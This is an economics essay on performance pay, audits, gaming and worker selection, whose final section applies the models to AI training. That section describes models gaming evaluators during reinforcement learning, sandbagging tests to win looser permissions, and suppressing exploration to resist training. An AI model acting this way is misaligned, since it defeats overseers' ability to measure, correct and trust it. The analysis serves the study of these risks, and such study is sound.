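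An installer had little to gain from gaming this scheme. Each job began with a customer's call and the company's computers tracked it, so an invented job would have been hard to hide. An installer could still have rushed the work, but a badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon afterwards, and the company knew who had fitted it. According to the 1996 draft, he had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he got any more paid jobs. In another arrangement, a randomly chosen colleague from the same shop did the repair without pay, which gave the others a reason to pressure careless installers. In the terms used here, *p* was high and the penalty grew with the damage. Safelite therefore supports Lazear's argument where the measure is hard to game, but provides little evidence about measures that are easy to game.

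Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, measured the incentive effect by itself through an experiment in a British Columbia tree-planting firm that normally paid by the tree. The firm divided each of three blocks of land in two and had nine randomly chosen men plant one part for a piece rate and the other for a fixed daily wage. The men didn't know they were in an experiment because the firm told them it hadn't yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

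Over 120 planter-days, half under each scheme, the men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. Shearer puts the gain at about 20%, which is close to the part of Safelite's gain that came from incentives. Selection can't explain the gain, because every planter worked under both schemes. Gaming is also unlikely, since the firm checked the planting and found no difference in quality.

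However, all nine men had already chosen to work for a firm that paid by the tree, and people who avoid such firms may respond less to a piece rate. The gain also varied with the ground, from about 8% on one block to 31% on another, and one planter planted only 15 more trees a day on piece rates.

### Higher piece rates in Malawi

Guiteras and Jack (2014), in *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, tested for incentive and selection effects among casual workers in rural Malawi. Each worker revealed the lowest piece rate she would accept, and the rate on offer was then drawn at random. The study could therefore measure the incentive effect by comparing the output of workers who had the same minimum but were paid different rates, and selection by comparing workers who had different minimums but were paid the same rate.

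Higher rates increased output but didn't attract more productive workers, and among men they attracted less productive ones. Guiteras and Jack suggest that imperfections in the local labour market prevented the sorting that occurs elsewhere.

Raising a piece rate can attract slower workers. Suppose two people could each earn 100 a day elsewhere, and one can complete 20 units a day while the other can complete 10. The faster worker will accept a piece rate of 5, but the slower one needs 10, so an employer that raises the rate from 5 to 10 adds the slower worker. In Lazear's argument, the faster worker would have a better alternative and might need the higher rate too, but she doesn't have that alternative if casual jobs pay good and bad workers about the same.

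The experiment also compared high piece rates with low ones, not with flat pay. A higher rate makes a job better for everyone who might take it. In the running example, the principal raises the bonus but also lowers the salary, and the lower salary puts less productive agents off. So the Malawi result doesn't contradict the example, but it shows that an employer can't improve its workforce just by paying more for each unit.

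### Choosing a pay scheme in the laboratory

In *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, Dohmen and Falk (2007) measured people's productivity on a multiplication task in a laboratory, then let them choose between fixed pay and pay that depended on output. The variable pay was a piece rate, a tournament or a share of joint revenue. Output was much higher among those who chose variable pay, largely because more productive people chose it.

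People's choices varied not only with their productivity but also with their willingness to take risks, how highly they rated themselves compared with others, and whether they were men or women. The agents in the running example care only about their average payoff, but a productive caller who hates uncertainty might turn down a contract worth 14 on average and take a salary of 13. An overconfident caller might accept a contract meant to keep her out. A bonus therefore selects for confidence and willingness to take risks as well as skill, and an employer may not want more of the first two.

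In *Selection, tournaments, and dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2015) paid participants according to the performance they reported and didn't check the reports. Participants tried a piece rate and a winner-take-all tournament, then chose between them. Those with a greater tendency to lie were more likely to choose the tournament. When the experimenters imposed the scheme, the tournament also led to more dishonesty and lower output than the piece rate. Both schemes rewarded false reports, so the experiment doesn't show whether dishonest people avoid flat pay.

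*Selection effects on dishonest behavior* cites more direct evidence from Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) that people who are willing to cheat tend to prefer performance pay when cheating can increase it. It also cites Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), who found that financial advisers with a record of misconduct were more likely to join deceptive advisory firms. However, those advisers were choosing an employer, and the firms may have differed in many ways besides how they paid.

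Honest people may also avoid gameable contracts. Konrad, Lohse and Simon (2021), in *Pecunia non olet*, proposed that people will give up money to earn their living honestly, and that the amount depends on how much they dislike lying. In their experiment, this dislike was the decisive factor in who chose to earn honestly. It corresponds to *c* in the running example, where a high *c* makes a gameable contract less valuable. An employer that tolerates false reports may therefore lose people who would not make them.

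Dishonest people are drawn to different kinds of job in different countries. In a survey experiment in Denmark, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, 2018) found that the more honest people were drawn to public service, while dishonest people cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. Studies in more corrupt countries had found a very different pattern. Barfort and colleagues compared sectors rather than pay schemes, but their explanation also matters for a charity that wants to attract callers with a large bonus. Even if audits made every lie unprofitable, a job that appeals mainly to people who care about money might attract more people who would lie if the audits stopped.

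## Choosing between flat pay, a bonus and a menu

With a bonus, the principal overpays less productive agents by less than with high flat pay, but must also pay for audits. Whether the bonus leaves the principal better off depends on how many applicants are productive. In the running example, suppose a true success is worth 40 to the principal, each audit costs 1.5, and an applicant who turns the contract down earns the principal nothing.

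### Profit per applicant

A productive agent succeeds nine times in ten, so she produces 36 on average, while a less productive agent produces 16. Under the bonus contract, the principal audits half of all claims, which costs 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.675 for a productive agent and 0.3 for a less productive one. If *x* is the share of applicants who are productive, the profits are:

| Contract | Profit from a productive applicant | Profit from a less productive applicant | Average profit per applicant |
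|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay of 7 | 0 (she refuses) | 16 − 7 = 9 | 9 − 9*x* |
| Flat pay of 14 | 36 − 14 = 22 | 16 − 14 = 2 | 2 + 20*x* |
| Salary 5, bonus 10 | 36 − 14 − 0.675 = 21.325 | 16 − 9 − 0.3 = 6.7 | 6.7 + 14.625*x* |

Low flat pay and the bonus are equally profitable when 9 − 9*x* = 6.7 + 14.625*x*, so *x* is 2.3 / 23.625, or about 10%. The bonus and high flat pay are equally profitable when *x* is 4.7 / 5.375, or about 87%. So low flat pay is best if fewer than about 10% of applicants are productive, high flat pay is best if more than about 87% are, and the bonus is best in between.

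When very few applicants are productive, attracting them isn't worth paying everyone else an extra 2. When nearly all are productive, overpaying the rest costs less than auditing everybody. Wrongly choosing the bonus in that case loses little, because high flat pay never beats it by more than the 0.675 saved on audits. If half of applicants are productive, the bonus earns about 14, compared with 12 for high flat pay and 4.5 for low flat pay.

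Now suppose an audit exposes a false claim only 20% of the time instead of 60%. The catch probability *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the largest bonus that keeps reports honest falls to 3.33. The principal has to raise the salary to 11 to keep the productive agent, which makes the contract worth 12.33 to the less productive one. Profit is then about 3.37 + 17.96*x*, and the bonus is best only when about 21% to 67% of applicants are productive.

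The range where the bonus is best depends on why *p* fell. If the principal made a third as many audits, each as good as before, it would also pay a third as much for them, and the bonus would be best from about 20% to 87%. More auditing would widen the range. If the principal checked about 64% of claims, it could safely pay a bonus of 14 with a salary of 1.4, and this contract would be best from about 2% to 88%.

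The principal could also keep auditing half of all claims, pay a bonus of 14 with a salary of 1.12, and accept some false claims. This would reduce the less productive agent's overpayment by 0.6. But she would fake a success in six out of ten attempts, at a cost of 1 each time, and the principal would have to cover that cost to keep her, which cancels the saving. The extra claims would also add 0.45 to the cost of auditing her, so in this example the principal does better with a smaller bonus that doesn't lead agents to lie.

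Better information about a project can attract weaker managers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance Is Bliss*, describe a firm that hires a manager for a project, gets a private signal about whether the project will succeed, and then decides whether to go ahead. If the signal is precise, the firm will back even a weak manager's project when the news is good, so weak managers apply. If the signal is poor, the firm relies more on the manager's ability, and weak managers have nothing to gain by applying. A small improvement in a poor signal can therefore lower the firm's profits. The finding concerns information that guides investment, and nobody in the model can fake the project's result, so it doesn't undermine the case for better audits of reported successes.

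### Effort and commitment

The comparison favours flat pay because it assumes that agents succeed just as often under flat pay as under a bonus. If flat pay lowered every agent's chance of success by two percentage points, the principal would lose 0.8 per hire, which is more than high flat pay can save on audits. The bonus would then beat high flat pay whatever the mix of applicants. Two points is a small drop, given that the tree planters in Shearer's experiment planted about 17% fewer trees on a fixed wage.

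The comparison also assumes that the principal audits as often as it promised, which favours the bonus. Suppose it can't commit to auditing, and an audit that exposes a lie recovers only the bonus. A quarter of claims are then false, as in the inspection game, and profit from the bonus contract falls to about 5.67 + 13.33*x*. The bonus is then best only if between about 15% and 55% of applicants are productive. If more than 70% are productive, less than a quarter of claims would be false even if every failed agent lied, so the principal would never audit. Everyone would collect 15, and flat pay of 14 would be cheaper.

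### Offering both contracts

The principal can also offer both a flat contract and a performance contract and let each agent choose, which economists call a menu. In the running example, the menu would include the salary of 5 with the bonus of 10, meant for productive agents, and flat pay, meant for the rest.

The flat pay must be at least 9, because a less productive agent can choose the performance contract instead, and it is worth 9 to her. A productive agent still chooses the performance contract, which gives her 14 on average. The agents sort themselves, but the less productive one gets 2 more than the 7 she could earn elsewhere. Once she has picked flat pay, the principal knows she is less productive and would like to pay her only 7, but if agents expected that, they would all choose the performance contract.

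So the menu costs as much in pay as offering the bonus contract alone. But it saves the 0.3 that the principal spent on auditing each less productive agent, because agents on flat pay make no claims worth checking.

Gaming weakens the sorting because the bonus must stay small enough to keep reports honest, which limits how different the two contracts can be. The table shows the flat pay the menu has to include when the principal keeps reports honest.

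| Catch probability *p* | Largest useful honest bonus | Salary with the bonus | Flat pay needed | Paid above the less productive agent's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can lie | 14 | 1.4 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 11 | 12.33 | 5.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 6.5 |

With no audits, the principal is paying both agents nearly 14 and might as well drop the menu.

With a menu, the principal can earn more by tolerating some lies than by preventing them. Suppose the performance contract is the gameable one, with a salary of 1.12 and a bonus of 14. It is worth 8.4 to a less productive agent, so flat pay of 8.4 is enough to keep her from choosing it. Less productive agents would lie most often, but flat pay gives them no reason to. Only productive agents still have the chance to lie, and they fail once in ten attempts. If the principal collects the penalties, it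 earns 7.6 from each less productive applicant and 21.15 from each productive one. With the honest menu it earns 7 and 21.325, so tolerating lies is more profitable when fewer than about 77% of applicants are productive.

This works only if all agents are equally good at lying. The less productive caller who assigns her invented pledges to donors who never answer the phone values the honest bonus contract at 14.1. To draw her away, the charity would have to offer flat pay of at least 14.1, and the productive callers would take that too.

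### A single employer and hidden productivity

When people can exaggerate by degrees, the principal must decide how closely to tie each type's pay to her reports. *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation* (Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic, 2014) combines this problem with hidden productivity. As in Crocker and Slemrod's model, shareholders can base the manager's pay only on the earnings she reports. Effort and exaggeration have the same kind of rising costs as in the linear example. How fast the cost of effort rises depends on the manager's ability, which she knows before she signs but shareholders don't. The cost of exaggeration rises at a rate that depends on how well the firm is governed, which both sides know.

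The model predicts that pay rises more steeply at high reported earnings than at low ones, and that it rises less steeply than it would if the manager couldn't manipulate her earnings. It also predicts that when manipulation is more costly, the firm is worth more, output is higher and the manager manipulates less.

With two types of agent, the earlier linear example shows how such results arise. Suppose there are equal numbers of less productive agents, with θ = 2, and more productive agents, with θ = 4, and *k* is still 0.25. Unlike in the running example, neither type could earn anything elsewhere. If the principal could tell them apart, it would pay the less productive agents a share of 0.5 of what they report and the more productive agents a share of 0.8.

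The principal can't tell the two agents apart, so the productive agent could take the contract meant for the less productive one. At any share β, she would gain 6β² more from that contract than the less productive agent would, because she produces more with the same effort. Both gain equally from exaggerating, so exaggeration doesn't affect this difference. The principal therefore has to give her at least 6β² above her alternative in her own contract. If the less productive agent's share is 0.5, the productive agent gets 1.5 more than her alternative. If the principal cuts that share to 0.2, the principal loses 0.36 on each less productive agent but saves 1.26 on each productive one.

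The principal does best by setting the less productive agent's share, β, at 0.2. Per unit of β, a slight increase would raise the surplus it gains from that agent by 4 − 8β, but it would have to leave the productive agent an extra 12β, and these amounts are equal at 0.2. The principal has no such reason to cut the productive agent's share, since there is no agent of higher productivity who could take her contract. Combined into one pay scale, the two contracts pay 20 cents for each extra dollar at low reports and 80 cents at high ones.

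Doubling *k* raises the shares from 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.22 and 0.89. Exaggeration falls by 44%, even though each false unit then earns more, and profit per agent rises from 3.40 to 3.78. If better governance made exaggeration impossible, the shares would be 0.25 and 1. The less productive agent would still get a quarter of what she produces instead of all of it, because the principal would still be trying to avoid overpaying the more productive one.

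### Several employers and one manager

Marinovic and Povel (2017), in *Competition for Talent under Performance Manipulation*, start with a similar single employer and then add competing employers. Their contracts can tie pay to the firm's later value as well as to the manager's report. The later value is harder to falsify but depends partly on luck, and the manager dislikes risk. A single employer gives the less productive manager incentives that are too weak, for the reason just described, while competition between employers makes the more productive manager's incentives too strong.

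No employer can make a profit on either type of manager, because a rival would offer that type slightly more. The less productive manager therefore gets everything she produces, under the contract that produces the most. The more productive manager should get everything she produces too, but an employer can't just raise her salary, because the less productive manager would apply for the same contract. It has to raise her share of results and cut the salary. The less productive manager gains less from the higher share and loses just as much salary, so she doesn't apply.

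In the linear example, the less productive agent gets a share of 0.5 and the whole surplus of 1 that she generates. The productive agent generates a surplus of 6.4 at a share of 0.8. If an employer gave her all of that surplus at that share, a less productive agent who took the same contract would get 6.4 − 6 × 0.8² = 2.56, well above the 1 she gets from her own contract. Employers therefore raise the share to about 0.93, which lowers the productive agent's surplus to about 6.22 and makes her contract worth exactly 1 to the less productive agent.

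| | Single employer | Competing employers | Highest total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive agent's share | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Productive agent's share | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Less productive agent's exaggeration | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Productive agent's exaggeration | 3.2 | 3.73 | 3.2 |
| Average surplus lost per agent | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 |

Competition increases exaggeration by both types but does less damage here than a single employer does. If faking gets easier, with *k* at a quarter of its value, the ranking reverses, and the loss per agent is about 0.03 under the single employer and about 0.32 under competition. If nobody can lie, competition causes no loss. Employers then let every agent keep exactly what she produces, and since this contract suits both types, the less productive agent has no better one to switch to.

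Marinovic and Povel prove the same pattern in general. Competition raises total surplus when misreporting is costly, when the manager minds risk very little or when the firm's later value is a precise measure of her work. It lowers total surplus when misreporting is cheap and the later value is a noisy measure or the manager is very averse to risk. It also does more harm than good if productive managers are common enough, since competition distorts their contracts, not the others'. (If they are too common, the model has no stable outcome of this kind.)

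Between 1980 and 2000, American chief executives' pay grew and became more dependent on performance, and misreporting increased. Marinovic and Povel note that growing competition for executives could have contributed to all three changes without any decline in corporate governance. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but much else changed in those twenty years, and their model doesn't measure how much competition contributed.

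### When competition damages unmeasured work

Competition for talent can also worsen the multitasking problem. Bénabou and Tirole (2014) study this in *Bonus Culture*, using a model where nobody misreports. Each worker has a measured task, such as sales, and an unmeasured one, such as cooperation or avoiding risks that show up years later. She does some of the unmeasured task because she cares about it. More effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring.

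If employers could see talent, they would all set the same moderate bonus rate, which balances the two tasks, and compete only on salary. Marinovic and Povel describe how, when talent is hidden, a single employer sets the less productive worker's rate too low, while competing employers set the more productive worker's rate too high.

The charity example illustrates the damage. Suppose a unit of effort on new calls brings in 10, while a unit spent thanking past donors saves 8. With suitable invented costs of effort, the best bonus is 6 per unit of calling. If a quarter of callers are talented, and the same effort from one of them brings in 13.3 more, competing charities will pay the talented callers 8 per unit. Their effort on calls rises by more than half, and their effort on thanking donors falls by half. The extra calls bring in more than the neglected donors would have given, but once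 the callers' effort and satisfaction count, everyone together is worse off by about 2.7 per talented caller.

No charity can fix this alone. If one lowered its rate to 6 and raised the salary to compensate, it would attract less productive callers and lose money on them. Bénabou and Tirole quote Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, who told the US inquiry into the financial crisis that a bank would lose its people if it didn't copy its rivals' pay.

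They find that competition is worse than a single employer when the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the two tasks compete strongly for effort, and the talent gap is small. The gap matters because, when it is small, a single employer has little overpayment to avoid and barely distorts anyone's pay, while competing employers still have to differentiate their contracts. The best outcome in the model lies between a single employer and full competition, when moving to another employer has some cost. Without the unmeasured task, competition would always be best.

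The evidence that competition increases performance pay is fairly good. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Cuñat and Guadalupe on two episodes of banking deregulation in the United States. In both, more competition raised variable pay and tied it more closely to performance, while fixed pay fell. Evidence that the new pay damaged unmeasured work is harder to find, because that work is unmeasured. Bénabou and Tirole point to surveys in which finance workers reported more pressure to break rules, and to a rise in retractions of fraudulent scientific papers, but these trends could have many causes.

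### Capping bonuses

If competition pushes bonuses too high, a regulator could cap them. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a cap at the best rate works perfectly as long as employers have no other way to attract talent. In the charity example, every charity would pay 6 per unit and offer all its callers the same salary. Productive callers would no longer have a better contract to leave for, and the donors would be thanked. A cap below 6 would do harm by weakening the motive to make calls.

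But employers may find other ways to attract productive workers, such as letting a doctor run a private practice on the side or an executive sit on other companies' boards. Such perks are usually worth less to the worker than they cost the employer, but they can still help with recruitment if productive workers value them more than other workers do.

Suppose a perk costs the charity 1 and is worth 0.5 to a productive caller and 0.3 to a less productive one. The charity can give it to productive callers and cut their salary by 0.5, which leaves them as well off as before and costs the charity a net 0.5 each. A less productive caller would lose 0.2 by taking that contract, so the charity can cut her salary by 0.2 without tempting her to switch. If a quarter of callers are productive, the charity spends 0.125 per caller and saves 0.15, so it offers the perk, but at 30% it would spend 0.15 and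 save only 0.14, so it doesn't.

Lowering the cap towards 6 makes things steadily better if employers don't offer the perk, but if they do, any cap low enough to have an effect makes things worse, because the perk wastes more than the excessive bonus did. Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar conclusion about caps on total pay. A small tax on earnings is safer, and in their model it always helps. It reduces the difference in pay that attracts less productive workers to the wrong contract, and while the tax is small it hardly distorts anything else.

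Nobody in the model can lie, so it leaves out another possible benefit of a cap, which is that a smaller bonus gives people less reason to lie. But the model also assumes that the regulator knows the best rate, and a regulator that had to guess might set the cap too low.

### Paying later

A charity could avoid much of this by paying for donations instead of pledges. Suppose 70% of real pledges lead to a donation and invented pledges never do. A bonus of 20 per donation is worth an average of 14 per real pledge and nothing per invented one. With a salary of 1.4, the productive caller expects to earn 14 and the less productive one expects to earn 7. In the running example, the charity needs no audits and overpays nobody, so this contract would be at least as profitable as either flat contract whatever the mix of applicants.

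Deferred pay removes the need to choose between flat pay and a gameable bonus when a reliable result arrives soon enough and people are willing to wait for it. But later results often depend on more than the agent's work. For example, an executive's successor can ruin the results of a good decision.

In Marinovic and Povel's model, the weight on the manager's report divided by the weight on later value should equal the cost of misreporting times her risk aversion times the variance of later value. If risk aversion times variance is 4 in the linear example with θ at 2 and *k* at 0.25, the two weights are equal, and the principal should pay a third of reported output and a third of later value. Adding this deferred pay cuts exaggeration from 2 to 1.33 and raises surplus from 1 to 1.33, compared with 2 if nobody could lie. The agent still exaggerates because part of her pay still depends on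 her report.

Many companies instead pay the bonus at once and reserve the right to take some of it back, which is called a clawback. Marinovic and Povel show that in their model this adds nothing new. Suppose the principal first pays the agent two thirds of reported output. If the later value is lower than the report, the principal takes back a third of the difference, and if it is higher, the principal pays the agent a third of the difference. The agent ends up with a third of the report plus a third of the later value, as before. Real clawbacks usually only take money back, and companies have to enforce them against people who may have spent it.

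An employer can also defer part of its workers' pay and keep it from anyone an audit catches. If the charity in the running example held back another 10 of each caller's earlier pay until it had finished its checks, the penalty would rise from 20 to 30, and the largest bonus that keeps callers honest would rise from 10 to about 14.3. The charity could then pay a bonus of 14 and stop overpaying the less productive callers. But honest callers would lose more to false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per true claim, a productive caller's average loss would rise from 1.35 per attempt to 1.98, and the charity would have to make up the difference or lose her.

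Competition for talent also discourages deferred pay. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to two tasks that employers can measure, one of which, such as long-term value, is measured less precisely. Competing employers raise the productive worker's reward for both tasks, but they raise it more for the precisely measured one, because a noisy reward is less attractive to someone who dislikes risk. If the long-term measure is noisy enough, she spends less effort on long-term value than before, even though it now pays better. Each employer would like to rely more on deferred pay and clawbacks, but would lose talent to rivals that don't. Some may even offer weaker clawbacks to attract talent. A rule requiring every employer to defer pay might help, though employers could still compete by offering other perks.

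## What pay, flat pay and refusal become for a learned system

Suppose the charity replaces its callers with an AI system that writes to donors and reports their pledges. People use "incentives" for three arrangements around such a system. Its developer rewarded some outputs more than others during training, the charity may promise the system a bonus in its instructions, and the charity pays a supplier to run it.

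The system is a learned system, meaning an AI model whose behaviour comes from training on rewards or examples. The person, program or model that scores its output is the evaluator. The three arrangements differ in who can turn them down, what a penalty takes away and what would count as flat pay:

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | What a penalty is | What flat pay is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Nobody | A lower number in the training calculation | The same reward for every output |
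| Incentives stated in instructions | The model can decline the task, but has no other employer | A sentence, unless the operator really withdraws something | Instructions that attach no stakes to the result |
| Payment to a supplier | The supplier | Money the buyer withholds, or a lost customer | A price that doesn't depend on quality |

### Flat pay in training

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of such algorithms, multiply each output's reward by the change in parameters that would make that output more likely. On average, the update is

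Σ π(*y*) × *R*(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y*)

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model produces output *y*, *R*(*y*) is the reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Since π(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y*) is just ∇π(*y*), a constant reward *R* gives an average update of *R* times the gradient of Σπ(*y*). The probabilities always add up to 1, so that gradient is zero.

Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and one parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the split. With a reward of 1 for either answer, each A raises the parameter by 0.3 and each B lowers it by 0.7. The average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If only A earned the reward, the average change would be 0.21, and A would become more common.

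*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states the general rule that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which output the model gave to a prompt. A salary, such as 5 added to every reward, therefore has no effect on training on average. It also can't affect who accepts the job, because a model can't turn the job down.

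When flat pay replaces a caller's bonus, she no longer has a reason to invent pledges and can stop immediately. Switching a model to a constant reward doesn't have this effect, because a constant reward doesn't change what the model learned in earlier training. A model that had invented pledges 1% of the time would continue to do so.

The update is zero only on average. In the example, a single B makes B more likely just because the model gave it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this "committal" behaviour and finds it when the baseline is low, because the agent then tends to repeat whatever it has tried. Many recent methods score each output against others for the same prompt. One of them is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses in its experiments. If every output in the group gets the same reward, none scores above or below the rest,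 and the reward produces no update.

Rewarding outputs by coin flip also gives them all the same average reward, but the individual rewards differ. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses a report that Qwen-Math models improved strikingly on a mathematics benchmark after training on such random rewards. One proposed explanation is a bias in the algorithm, which limits the percentage by which an update can raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). Tokens that are already likely can therefore gain more in absolute terms. The findings conflict, and the subtitle of *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this kind of training to contaminated data. For now, these reports are a reason to treat the zero update as a result that holds on average under a simple algorithm.

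### Stronger rewards and gaming

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to preserve what earlier training achieved. This has nothing to do with the penalty *F* for a caught lie. It equals a penalty weight, *w*, times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. The probability of each output is proportional to

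starting probability × exp(reward / *w*)

Only the reward divided by *w* matters, so halving the weight has the same effect as doubling every reward. A low penalty weight therefore acts like a large bonus. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a very large weight leaves the model unchanged, while a weight approaching zero makes it produce only the highest-reward outputs among those the starting model could produce.

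In an invented example, the starting model truly succeeds at a task 0.1% of the time, games the evaluator 1% of the time and fails honestly the other 98.9%. The evaluator passes 95% of true successes, 70% of gamed outputs and no honest failures. An output gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise.

| Penalty weight | True success | Gaming | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
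| 1 | 0.3% | 2% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 23% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 43% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 94% | 6% | Almost 0 |

Gaming rises at first because it starts out ten times as common as true success. At a weight of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of true success, relative to honest failure, by 116 and those of gaming by only 33, but gaming's initial lead means its share still grows more. At 0.1, the multipliers are about 13,360 and 1,097. The multiplier for true success is now about twelve times the one for gaming, which is enough to make true success more common than gaming.

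Gaming increases as long as its average reward, 0.70, is higher than the average across all the model's outputs. The overall average stays below 0.70 while most outputs are honest failures. Once true successes become common, it rises above 0.70 and gaming starts to decline. The turning point is at a weight of about 0.12, where the model games about 48% of the time.

A larger bonus never has this second effect on the callers in the running example. Their chances of success are fixed, so it can only make lying more tempting. Training also changes how often the model succeeds, so gaming has to compete with real work. The model also has no largest honest bonus, because training makes gaming more common whenever gamed outputs earn more than the model's average reward, however small the reward for gaming is.

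Gaming eventually falls only because the evaluator passes true successes more often than gamed outputs. If it passed both equally often, gaming would stay ten times as common as true success at every weight and would level off at about 91%. If the pass rates were swapped, to 95% for gamed outputs and 70% for true successes, the model would game 53% of the time at a weight of 0.2 and 99.9% of the time at 0.05. Gaming would then start out more common and also earn more reward, so lowering the weight would never reduce it.

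The formula also assumes that training finds the best balance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the exponential formula as an idealised form of this kind of training. A real algorithm learns from samples. In 100 attempts, the starting model has a 90% chance of producing no true success and a 63% chance of producing at least one gamed output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only counteracts this. So a real model might settle on gaming before it produces enough true successes to learn from.

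The penalty does little to prevent this if the starting model already games. A model that switched entirely to gaming would have a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty is 0.23, while gaming earns 0.70. *ARMOR* (2026) makes the same point about training runs that use the best model so far as the starting point. A model can collapse onto a few shortcuts without incurring a high penalty if the reference model already produces them, while an extreme penalty hinders every change, good or bad.

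A penalty like the one in the pay contract is a negative reward for a learned system. Suppose the evaluator deducts 1 whenever it rejects a claimed success, and honest failures avoid the deduction because the model admits them. At a weight of 0.1, gaming drops from 43% to about 6% and true success rises from 53% to 84%. The developer could deduct 20 instead, since nothing like limited liability caps the penalty. But the evaluator also rejects 5% of true successes, so a true success would then earn −0.05 on average, while admitting failure would earn 0. The model would admit failure more than 99.9% of the time.

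### Selection and refusal without a participation constraint

Training has no participation constraint, because nobody asks a model whether its reward is worth more than its best alternative. A developer can still select among models by training several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. With the evaluator in the example, a candidate that truly succeeds 60% of the time and never games would pass 57% of the time. Another that succeeds 30% of the time and games the rest would pass 77.5% of the time, so the developer would keep it. The gaming model only has to score higher to be kept, whereas a skilled gamer among the charity's callers could displace an honest productive caller only if the gamer valued the contract more than the honest caller did.

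The nearest thing to refusal is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses it in a setting where a developer tests a model and then decides what it may do. The model may be more or less capable, and its choices may be biased away from what the developer wants. A capable model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks, so a high score proves ability, while a low score could come from either a weak model or a capable one that is sandbagging.

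As a numerical example of their setup, suppose the right amount for a model to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The model knows the right amount but tends to overspend, and the developer's loss grows with the square of the error. There are two equally likely types of model. The less capable type can handle up to $800 and overspends by $200, while the more capable type can handle $1,000 and overspends by $400. If the developer knew which type it had, it would cap the first at $800 and the second at $600. But if the caps depend on test scores, the more capable type can get the looser cap by scoring badly. The best the developer can do is ignore the scores and cap both at about $684.

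Now suppose the more capable type overspends by only $200 and the less capable one by $400. The best caps are $800 for the more capable type and $600 for the other. The more capable type would only lower its own cap by scoring badly, and the less capable type can't pass the harder test, so the developer does as well as if it could see both ability and bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that caps of this kind produce honest scores only if they never tighten as the score rises.

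A sandbagging model is like a productive agent who takes the contract meant for a less productive one, except that it gains looser permissions instead of money. Unlike a caller who turns down flat pay, the model remains available, so the developer can test it again.

The analysis applies only if the model's behaviour depends on the consequences of its score. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge, and evidence that models can tell evaluations from real use at rates well above chance. Because training changes what a model pursues in complicated ways, they treat its "preferences" as unknown and possibly just shorthand for coherent behaviour. A developer therefore can't infer from the training reward what the trained model will do when a test score affects its permissions.

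A model could also resist being trained. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Jang and others in 2026 in which models held back exploration, so that a capability never appeared during training. This could work because, under the exponential formula, training multiplies starting probabilities, so an output that never appears can't become more common. If the starting model in the example cut its rate of true successes from 0.1% to 0.0001%, at a weight of 0.05 it would end up gaming about 98.5% of the time instead of 6%.

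### Bonuses that exist only in the instructions

An operator can also write the incentive into the model's instructions, as researchers do to test how models behave under pressure. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes prompts that promise a completion bonus a thousand times larger than normal, or say that contradicting the user will permanently "retire" the assistant. *CoffeeBench* (2026) tells models that run simulated coffee roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced, which is more than any model had reached without a target. When the models only had to maximise profit, none showed misconduct or messaged its rival. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) separates prompts that order a particular result from prompts that only state what depends on it. Only the second kind resembles performance pay.

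Su's proposal *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026) argues that text such as "you will be rewarded" is not an incentive, because it meets none of three conditions. The operator must set a definite quantity that the agent can observe before it acts. That quantity must depend on verified results, not the agent's own claims. It must also change what the agent can do or what it gets. Su would instead have software give a long-lived AI assistant a larger computing budget, a better underlying model or wider permissions when its verified record improves, and take them away when that record worsens.

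The evidence so far is limited. In a simulation, the full system raised the value produced per unit of resources from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the share of claimed successes that were false from 33% to 11.5%. But the simulated agent responds to incentives because Su programmed it to. Even in this simulation, changing the agent's permissions had a large effect on value per unit of resources, while raising or lowering the bonus had no statistically clear effect.

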